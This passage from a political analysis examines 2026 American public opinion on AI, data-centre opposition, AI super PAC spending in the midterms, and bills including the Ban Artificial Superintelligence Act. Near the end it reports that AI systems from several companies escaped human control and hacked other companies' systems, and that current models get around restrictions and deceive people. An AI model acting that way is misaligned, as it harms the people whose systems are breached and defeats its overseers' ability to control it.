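There is less evidence about individual owners. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a poll of 1,801 people in which 49% had an unfavourable opinion of Mark Zuckerberg and a third had a favourable one. In the same poll, 30% had an unfavourable opinion of Altman, 26% had a favourable one and 44% had no opinion of him.

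This weakens the argument that people will direct their anger at AI's owners because they are famous. Zuckerberg became famous through Facebook, and people may dislike him for reasons unrelated to AI. Altman has been in the news far more since the Hugging Face breach in July, so more voters probably have an opinion of him now.

Republicans and Democrats also see the companies differently. In May, Axios (2026) reported that Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies, based on its annual reputation survey with the Harris Poll. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Meta, Nvidia and X also widened. Anger at AI companies might therefore have been a better basis for a left–right coalition in 2024 than it is now.

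### Data centres

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. In December 2025, the polling project Navigator Research found that 32% of Americans opposed one in their community. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that by September 2026, 58% did, and the share who were strongly opposed had doubled to 36%. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed. Navigator works to help progressives, but other pollsters found at least as much opposition. A Quinnipiac poll in March found 65% opposed, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026).

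People oppose data centres mainly for practical reasons. In Navigator's poll, 44% worried that data centres would use too much energy and raise utility bills, and 38% worried that they would use up scarce water. Fewer, 24%, raised the complaint that sounds most like populism, that data centres are approved in secret and residents have no say.

MAGA respondents to CNBC's survey are the best evidence that people can oppose a data centre without opposing AI. Most wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI, but only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one. Among all voters, 63% did not want one nearby.

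The table sets out one poll for each of the five questions.

| View | Pollster, date and sample (2026) | All | By party | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | 64% | Democrats 76%, Republicans 54% | Labow |
| AI is bad for society | Ipsos, 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | 57% | Democrats 63%, Republicans 47% | ABC News |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March, 1,330 adults | 65% | Majorities of both | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
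| Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac, published 30 September, national poll of adults | 74% | Republicans trust most AI companies more than Democrats do (Harris Poll, May) | Quinnipiac University; Axios |
| Would oppose a data centre in the community | Navigator, published 17 September, national poll | 58% | Democrats 63%, Republicans 53% | Boudreau |

These figures support a narrower claim than the one about Big Tech. Most Americans want AI to slow down, want more regulation, distrust the people who run AI companies and do not want a data centre nearby. Majorities in both parties want more regulation and oppose having a data centre nearby. Republicans are almost evenly split on AI's speed and on whether it harms society, and they trust the companies more than Democrats do.

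### Whether Republicans and Democrats have the same reasons

Republicans and Democrats share some fears about AI. In the October Ipsos poll, majorities of both saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, eliminate many jobs and leave people unable to make their own decisions. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The two groups gave similar answers on both questions.

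Democrats and Republicans disagree much more about inequality. Ipsos found that 66% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase it. This complicates Reich's expectation that anger at AI will unite people against concentrated wealth. A Republican truck driver may well fear that AI will take his job without minding that it makes someone else rich. Bannon's attacks on "oligarchs" could still appeal to him if, for example, he believes that technology companies have silenced conservatives.

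Views of AI differ less by income than by party. Similar majorities at every income level told Ipsos that AI carried a high risk of greater inequality, and majorities in every income group expected it to eliminate many jobs. These results fit Wooldridge's view that a secure income doesn't keep people from resenting AI, although people can see a risk without resenting anyone for it.

Democrats are also more worried than Republicans about the gravest dangers. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks in general very serious. That poll was taken from 18 to 21 September, just after the assembly.

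The parties also want different things from AI policy. AP-NORC found Republicans more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more likely to stress the environment. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported earlier that month on growing concern about AI's environmental effects. That concern may have grown in both parties, but a campaign focused on the environment would still appeal more to Democrats.

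### How much AI matters to voters

A majority has less political influence if its members care more about other issues. Surveys have long found that well over 80% of Americans favour background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has never required them, partly because opponents of gun control are more likely to base their vote on the issue.

AI still ranks low among voters' priorities. Navigator asked what the president and Congress should focus on, allowing several answers, and 16% named AI, up from 7% in December. Inflation and the cost of living were named by 60%, jobs and the economy by 44%, and health care by 38%. When *The Argument*, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June and counted only their top two issues, AI's share was 6%.

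Even people who expect a catastrophe often put other issues first. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported from the same poll that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of them, 25% of all voters, did not put AI among their top two issues.

Some voters who seem not to care about AI may instead be frightened of it but doubt that any candidate can help. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, the film about killer robots, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." *The Argument* also conducted its poll before the July breach and the September warnings.

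Rankings can also understate AI's importance by counting worries about AI as worries about the economy. Theusch said his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own, so he might answer "jobs" if a pollster asked him to name the country's biggest problem. Since 65% of Americans see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, some of those who rank the economy first are probably thinking partly of AI.

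Most people with strong feelings about AI oppose it, which gives its critics an advantage that supporters of gun control lack. In the October Ipsos poll, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". If a few people do choose a candidate because of AI, most will probably be voting against it.

In Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but it is uncertain how many would put that issue ahead of others when they vote. A Republican who wants both guardrails and a border wall may have to choose between a candidate who supports one and a candidate who supports the other, and pollsters rarely ask which policy such voters would give up.

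Neither party has won much trust on AI. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party would handle each of 13 issues better. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. The next-highest "neither" share was 41%, for corruption in government. Political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on the Annenberg survey for ScienceBlog, saw "real potential rewards to either party" if it could convince the public it had the right approach.

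The Democrats' lead also depends on the question. It was 7 points in the Ipsos poll and only 2 in the AP-NORC poll, where 39% trusted neither party. Quinnipiac didn't offer "no difference between the parties" as an answer, though people could volunteer it, and the Democrats led by 13 points, 42% to 29%. That poll covered registered voters rather than all adults, but part of the larger lead probably came from people who would have picked "neither" if offered it. Only about half of the parties' own supporters in the AP-NORC poll thought their side would handle AI better.

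## Whether ties to AI companies now cost elected officials

Few voters rank AI among their most important issues, but a politician could still lose votes by seeming too close to the companies that build it. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an In These Times article by Stephanie Jordan and Mary Armas, argues that politicians were already feeling this pressure. It came out on 14 September 2026, the day before the Pro-Human Assembly, and is about the protests that local groups held during Congress's August recess.

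### The August protests

Jordan is fighting a data centre in her part of Michigan. Armas is a high-school student who says AI is harming her education and her classmates' mental health. They write that they aren't afraid of AI but reject the version a few powerful corporations are selling. Those corporations also pay for election campaigns, so Jordan and Armas want to hold politicians to account and force corporate money out of politics.

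Some of the protesters they describe objected to particular donations. In New Jersey, young people marched against Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, for taking thousands of dollars from AI firms. In Hazleton, Pennsylvania, dozens of people gathered outside the office of another Republican, Rob Bresnahan, to ask him to oppose new data centres and refuse contributions from technology billionaires such as Peter Thiel.

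The protests were fairly small. Jordan and Armas count more than a thousand participants at more than 40 events, including over 300 people in New York and over 100 in Ypsilanti, Michigan. If the total was close to a thousand, the other events averaged fewer than 20 people each, a turnout that a member of Congress can easily ignore.

In Ypsilanti, the township board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium on large electrical expansion, and the water board said it would not supply data centres for up to a year. But the residents were fighting the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory over a building that the two institutions plan to use for nuclear weapons research. Jordan and Armas don't mention any AI company donating to anyone on either board. The case shows that local politicians will act against an unpopular building, though the university still intends to build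 it.

The Common Dreams essay of 28 September is hopeful because Americans have built great movements against powerful corporate interests before. Its title begins with "Wanted", which implies that no organised movement against the AI oligarchs existed yet. Without one, angry voters cannot easily find out who took the industry's money or agree on whom to vote against.

### Leading the Future and its rival

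The industry was much better organised. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the group $25 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

Besides light regulation, the group wants a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Supporters say a small company cannot follow fifty different laws. Critics reply that Congress has passed so little on AI that overriding the states would leave almost no rules. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described another purpose, punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules.

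Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the donors build an enormous fund, spend some of it against politicians who support regulation they oppose, and spend the rest on current and potential allies in both parties. The group needs to attack only a few politicians, because legislators who see a colleague lose may drop their own bills.

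A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. In June, NPR's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) described the contest between the two networks as a proxy war over what the future should look like.

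So a candidate with "AI money" may have support from people who want more regulation. Someone who cares mainly about safety will see a big difference between the two networks. An AI populist may not, because both depend on very rich people from the industry, and Amodei runs one of the companies that Sanders wants to restrain.

Sledge found in Federal Election Commission records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By November, AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

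The records may be incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says the group routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules.

### Alex Bores

Leading the Future targeted Bores because of the RAISE Act, which he co-wrote as a member of the New York State Assembly. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating a weaker version than the legislature had passed. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, which is trivial for OpenAI or Google. The industry was probably more worried that other states would copy the law than about the fines.

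Bores then ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to take the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. He finished second in the June primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly.

But Bores lost even though more AI money supported him than opposed him. Stan puts Public First's spending on his behalf at about $15 million. Sledge's total for both sides is $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of Stan's two figures, perhaps because they counted up to different dates or included different groups. On either count, Public First spent at least one and a half times as much as Leading the Future.

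Bores may have lost because of the AI money spent against him, since attack ads may do more damage per dollar than supportive ads can repair. It is also plausible that Public First's help hurt him, because a candidate who promises to stand up to AI companies could look less independent when a network with links to one of them spends $15 million on his campaign.

Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Jerrold Nadler, the long-serving congressman whose retirement opened the seat, and had deep connections in local Democratic politics. The race attracted other well-known candidates, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. A candidate can easily come second in such a field even if no one spends millions to defeat him.

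Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so voters did not have to choose between a critic of AI and a supporter. Leading the Future kept Bores, who wrote a law it disliked, out of Congress, but the winner held similar views. The group also avoided defending AI in its advertising. One ad attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the immigration authorities. The group's strategists apparently thought Manhattan Democrats cared more about deportations than about state AI rules.

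The defeat may still have frightened other legislators, which was part of the purpose of the spending. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", according to Bot Mutiny. As the losing candidate, he had a reason to say so, but the race did make him well known enough to speak at the assembly.

Manny Rutinel is a useful comparison. As a state legislator, he sponsored Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. In November he unseated Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman, so sponsoring the law didn't end his political career. His path was easier in one respect, because all the AI money that White lists in his race supported him.

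### Refusing the money

Candidates can return a cheque from an AI executive, but if a super PAC runs unwanted advertisements on their behalf, they can only ask it publicly to stop.

A pledge to refuse AI money can limit only direct donations. In the 2026 cycle, an individual may give a congressional candidate at most $3,500 per election, so even several executives together can give only tens of thousands of dollars. A candidate could refuse every such donation and still benefit from millions in outside spending. Bresnahan could reject billionaires' contributions, as protesters asked, but that would not affect the largest sums.

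Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro are organisers from Make the Road Action, which campaigns among working-class Latino voters. After the election, they wrote in *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, that rejecting Big Tech's money "helped deliver wins" to candidates who ran against the companies. Their clearest example is Will Lawrence, who won Michigan's 7th district from Tom Barrett, a Republican who had taken substantial contributions from technology executives and voted to stop states from regulating AI.

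Lawrence campaigned for making AI companies accountable, linking this to household costs and lost jobs as well as safety. His victory shows that a candidate can win a closely divided district with AI as a major theme. It is weaker evidence about pledges, because Llerena and Oshiro describe his platform but name no candidate who signed a pledge or gave money back. Candidates who attack AI companies also tend to get few offers of money from their executives, so they give up little by refusing.

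### The November results

The Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, published in *TIME*, Chow (2026) wrote that opposition to data centres had helped to shape key races and that super PACs favouring AI had struggled to turn their money into victories. The next morning, White (2026) reviewed each competitive race in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The table shows the races in which AI groups had spent money.

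| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from groups linked to Leading the Future | Lost to Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost to Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
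| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost to Josh Turek (Democrat) |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican), including an ad from Alliance for a Better Future | Lost to Adam Hamilton (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Lost to Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
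| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Lost to Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Lost to Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Beat Dan Osborn (independent) |

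Republicans lost eight of these nine races. The results did not obviously depend on whether the AI money came from a group that wanted light or strict rules, or on whether it supported or opposed the Republican. Public First, for example, spent money supporting Marques and opposing Evans, and both lost. Stan cites a similar finding from *Fortune* that most Republicans backed by either side of the industry's fight lost. The simplest explanation for most of these results is that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats.

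#### South Carolina

The South Carolina race is the best single case for the view that AI money has become a liability. Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", so voters heard about Graham's ties to the industry during the campaign. Leading the Future also spent more on this race than on any other competitive general-election race. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, which is higher than White's figure, but both agree that it failed. South Carolina had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998.

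But Democrats also won Senate seats that year in Texas, for the first time since 1988, and in Kansas, for the first time since 1932. AI groups had spent only $81,000 in Kansas. Whatever swayed voters in those states could also have swayed voters in South Carolina. The industry's support also had not stopped Graham from winning her Republican primary runoff.

#### Cryptocurrency and Musk

Cryptocurrency companies are a useful comparison because they also did badly, despite spending even more than AI companies and provoking no comparable protests. They spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator, from winning a seat in Ohio, but he won. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) called the night a sweeping win for Democrats and an enormous loss for the crypto industry.

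*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups had spent $125.5 million backing Republicans and $45 million backing Democrats. In a Democratic year, a group that divides its money this way will have spent much of it on losing candidates, even if no voter knows who funded the advertisements.

White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, interprets the results as a backlash against technology money in general. White writes that after the primaries she could not tell whether voters were rejecting such spending or the groups had simply opposed strong candidates, and that November gave a clearer answer. She may be right, but Fairshake had supported the Republican in all three competitive general elections it lost, so the answer is less clear than she suggests.

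Her point about win rates is more convincing. A Fairshake spokesman claimed the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A super PAC can therefore raise its win rate by spending small amounts on candidates who will win anyway. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, so its victories there are little evidence that AI money wins races.

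Elon Musk spent $446 million on the midterms. Outside Texas, the candidates he backed won only one of 21 races, according to Steinhorn's *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (2026). Some voters may have punished candidates for his support. But Steinhorn writes that voters were also rejecting rising prices and the conduct of immigration agents, among other things, and both would have hurt Republicans even without Musk's money.

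#### Members of Congress who took technology money

Llerena and Oshiro's figures seem more damning. By their count, about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost, as did six of the eight who received the most from its executives. More than nine in ten House members who seek re-election usually win, so losses by about half are very high.

The donations may not have caused it. Donors give the most to incumbents in close races, who need the money most, and in a Democratic year Republicans in close races are the most likely to lose. Bresnahan, Barrett and Ryan Mackenzie, another Pennsylvania Republican on the organisers' list, had all won their seats from the Democrats in 2024 by less than four points, so even a small swing would have unseated them. A fair test would compare them with Republicans in equally close districts who took no money from technology executives, but Llerena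 and Oshiro do not make that comparison.

They have a better example in Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat they describe as pro-technology, who lost to a progressive in what they call an "AI proxy battle". A national swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain why a Democrat lost to someone to his left. But Gomez was already vulnerable to such a challenge. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, he beat a more left-wing Democrat by less than three points. The 2026 race was still too close to call the next morning, so AI money could have changed the result, but so could many other things.

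#### Data centres on the ballot

Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. This is much stronger evidence of public anger than any of the congressional races, because ballot measures have no party labels and each covers one subject. The result is remarkable even though the places that hold such votes are probably the ones where opposition is already strong.

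Voters who oppose data centres do not necessarily punish politicians for taking AI money. A resident can vote against a data centre because of her water supply and, on the same ballot, re-elect a congressman who took donations from the company building it, perhaps without knowing that he did. Llerena and Oshiro cite a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 56% of voters called data centres a key issue in choosing whom to support for Congress. Far fewer voters name AI when pollsters ask about priorities, and people often call an issue important when a pollster mentions it.

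### Why Leading the Future held back

The industry's behaviour suggests that it saw a risk. The two networks spent most of their primary money on competitive races, especially the one in Manhattan, but changed course in the autumn. Sledge calculated from FEC records and independent race ratings that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future could have spent more, since it finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

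Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how much the public disliked them. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a non-profit that monitors campaign finance, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Llerena and Oshiro likewise say Leading the Future pulled back because it feared hurting the candidates it supported. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

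The strategists know more than outsiders about how voters react to their advertisements, so their caution deserves some weight. But they may have been more worried about the next Congress than about voters. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026), reported that crypto lobbyists who tried to repair relations with Democrats after the election met "a wall of resentment" over the campaign against Brown. An AI group that expected the Democrats to win had good reason to avoid antagonizing them by staying out of close races, even if its support would not have lost any candidate votes.

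### Liability, advantage or neither

The 2026 results do not show how much AI money hurt candidates, because nearly all the politicians whose defeats people attribute to the industry's support were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost every competitive race. Gomez is the main exception, but one close race is not enough to establish a pattern.

The opposite view, that AI money still wins races, has even less support. Leading the Future's most famous success was a primary in which its side spent less and the winner agreed with much of what the loser had said about AI. It lost the competitive general election on which it spent the most. Candidates it backed in safe seats won, but they would have won without it.

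Political scientists generally find that advertising changes few votes in general elections, where most people follow their party. It can matter more in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party and often know little about the candidates. If AI money now hurts the candidates it supports, the effect is most likely to show in Democratic primaries, because Democrats are more hostile to AI than Republicans are. A primary between two similar Democrats would be a useful test if the industry supported only one of them and the other made that support a central issue.

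Many Democrats had not yet tried to make ties to AI companies a political liability. Five days before the assembly, Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, complained that the party had done little to turn anger at Big Tech into a platform, with the partial exception of data centres. Voters are unlikely to punish a politician for ties that no opponent mentions. Andrews's nickname for Graham may encourage others to try, since campaigns copy attacks that seem to have worked, even when no one can prove they did.

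Democratic officials with ties to the AI industry had not yet lost influence within the party. A week and a half before the Common Dreams essay appeared, Goldstein (2026) reported in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* that members of the commission drafting the party's AI policy had received outsized support from the industry's groups. Some may have received that support because of moderate views they would have held anyway. But if party leaders had thought AI money was a serious liability, they would probably have chosen other people.

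## Whether the anger has produced law

The day after the assembly, Janssen wrote in *The New Republic* that the event had shown "a real hunger to take on AI oligarchs", but that it was still unclear how this would lead to concrete action. She pointed to the short speeches by House members that opened the conference, which she thought showed how divided Congress was over regulating AI. She found Casar's call for a ban the most stirring. The audience that applauded him had been invited to a conference on the dangers of AI, so the applause is poor evidence of how the House would vote.

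The American Federation of Teachers, which sponsored the newsletter, had also worked with Rep. Greg Casar. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, joined a press call to announce his AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax some uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts. Casar's office listed the union among the bill's supporters. A reader might therefore discount Janssen's praise of Casar's speech. The sponsorship doesn't explain her doubt about results as easily, because a sponsor allied with the speakers would presumably prefer to read that they were winning.

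Congress had given her good reason for doubt. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in an interview that summer that he could not name one law with guardrails on AI that House Republican leaders had passed that term, according to his office. On 10 August, Casar led a group of 18 members who asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, as his office announced in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). Even after the alarming news of early September, Shepard and Birnbaum saw "little sign of any imminent action".

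The table lists what politicians did or proposed over the next two months.

| Date (2026) | Measure | Backers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | Ratepayer Protection Act | Nearly the whole House | The House passed it and sent it to the Senate |
| 16 September | Pause on advanced AI | Elizabeth Warren | None (a public position) |
| 23 September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | A bill that has not become law |
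| 29 September | Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna | A planned bill |
| 29 September | White House accord | Trump and AI companies | Voluntary |
| November | Ban on AI that builds better AI | Casar | A proposal for the next Congress |

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

A day after the assembly, the House voted 417 to 3 to pass an AI-related bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to keep data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills. Portuondo and Davidson (2026) reported in *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* that every Republican present voted for it. The three opponents were all progressive Democrats: Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Delia Ramirez of Illinois.

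The bill would amend a 1978 energy law to make states consider a federal standard for very large users of electricity. Under that standard, data centres would pay the full cost of the new power plants and transmission lines they need. But states could still reject it. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, called the bill "basically a voluntary structure". He had introduced his own bill over the summer to make AI companies and other large users finance the grid infrastructure they need.

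Even people who liked the House bill expected little from it. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, said in Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) that it usefully expressed support for what states and towns were already doing but would have limited direct effect. Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a trend of states adopting special electricity rates for large users and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterms.

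Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the bill with Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, and it attracted 35 Republican and seven Democratic co-sponsors. But the only votes against it came from the populist left. Ramirez had co-led Casar's August letter demanding hearings with AI executives. She and the other two probably agreed with progressives who complained that the bill did not do enough to make technology companies pay.

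Neither AI incidents nor the companies' warnings explain the vote well. Santaliz (2026), in *House votes to curb AI data center costs*, reported it alongside the AI executives' call that weekend for a slowdown. But Davidson (2026), in *House committee approves data center energy bill*, reported on 21 July that the House energy committee had approved the bill that day, though Roll Call later dated the committee vote to June. Republican leaders at first would not commit to a vote by the full House, but colleagues in tight races pressed them to hold one. By 11 September, a day or two before Dario Amodei published his essay, Politico was reporting that the vote would take place the following Tuesday.

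The main cause was voters' anger at data centres. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in late August, 65% of respondents, including 52% of Republicans, opposed an AI data centre in their community. Evans and Castor were among their parties' most vulnerable members, and many of the Republican co-sponsors were also in close races. *House Republicans Pass the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), from Speaker Mike Johnson's office, claimed the credit for Republicans. Evans still lost his seat in November, as did Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who led the Senate version.

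Republicans could also support the bill without defying Trump. He had written in August that communities that turned data centres away would be "backwards and poor", but his administration had already persuaded more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others to sign a voluntary pledge on electricity costs. The bill would write parts of that pledge into law. It also would not impose limits on what AI companies may build, the main demand at the assembly.

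### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and Sanders want to impose such a limit. News reports date their bill to either 3 or 23 September because Sanders publicised it twice. On 3 September, his office announced "forthcoming legislation" under a headline saying that the two men were "to Introduce" it. His office's list of press releases dates the introduction to 23 September. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) was therefore 20 days early. The bill had no number on the day it was introduced, but it is now S. 5493 in the Senate.

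The bill's sponsors define superintelligence broadly. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the term covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Many researchers would call a machine that only matches people artificial general intelligence, and reserve "superintelligence" for one that surpasses them. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

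The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. These traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Other advanced development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one.

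A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

#### Whether it would ban today's AI

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would nevertheless outlaw the leading companies' current models. One of the bill's six precursor traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors said in their own press release of 23 September that today's models "can automate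 research to build smarter AI". They also said that these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the listed traits.

Casar and the article can both be right. A program that reads X-rays has none of these traits and would stay legal, while the most capable general-purpose models have several. Sanders might be content with that, since he wants to stop the most advanced work. But the ban covers possessing and funding such a system as well as developing it, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone, so if Congress passed the bill as written, courts would have to decide how much deception counts, and people who never intended to build a superintelligence could face prosecution. Narrower definitions would solve much of this without weakening the ban on superintelligence.

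#### Support and prospects

The bill's two sponsors, Sanders and Casar, are both progressives, so it is not the work of a left–right alliance. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, was a natural ally on the right but declined to endorse it. He said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable AI deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

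Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Bills not enacted by the end of the current Congress in early January will expire. Sanders and Casar can reintroduce theirs after the Democrats take control of both chambers, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

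The bill may have more influence on the Democratic Party. Progressives hoped that presidential candidates would adopt the ban, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). Several possible candidates for 2028 were already producing their own plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland published one the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Newsom's order is modest, but unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, it took effect.

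#### Why Sanders proposed it in September

AI incidents best explain the bill's timing. When Sanders announced it on 3 September, his office pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. It also said that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. The announcement came before Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei published his essay, and Reich and most of the other commentators on the assembly wrote their articles.

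The announcement also quoted earlier statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause development if their technology became too dangerous. Sanders accused the companies of racing ahead without acting on those statements, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to their word.

But Sanders wanted to restrain the industry before the July breach, having proposed a moratorium on new data centres in March. The incidents better explain why he went on to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios. By 23 September he was also citing the executives' own warnings. He told reporters that if the executives acknowledged they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

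### The argument about China

NPR reported that Johnson and Trump argue such curbs would let China overtake the United States, which Johnson called a threat to every American. Trump made the same case to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said the United States was leading China "by a lot".

Sanders's answer is a treaty that would bind both the United States and China. He introduced the bill the week Xi was in Washington for a state visit, and again urged Trump to negotiate with Xi. The bill would require the new department and the State Department to pursue such agreements.

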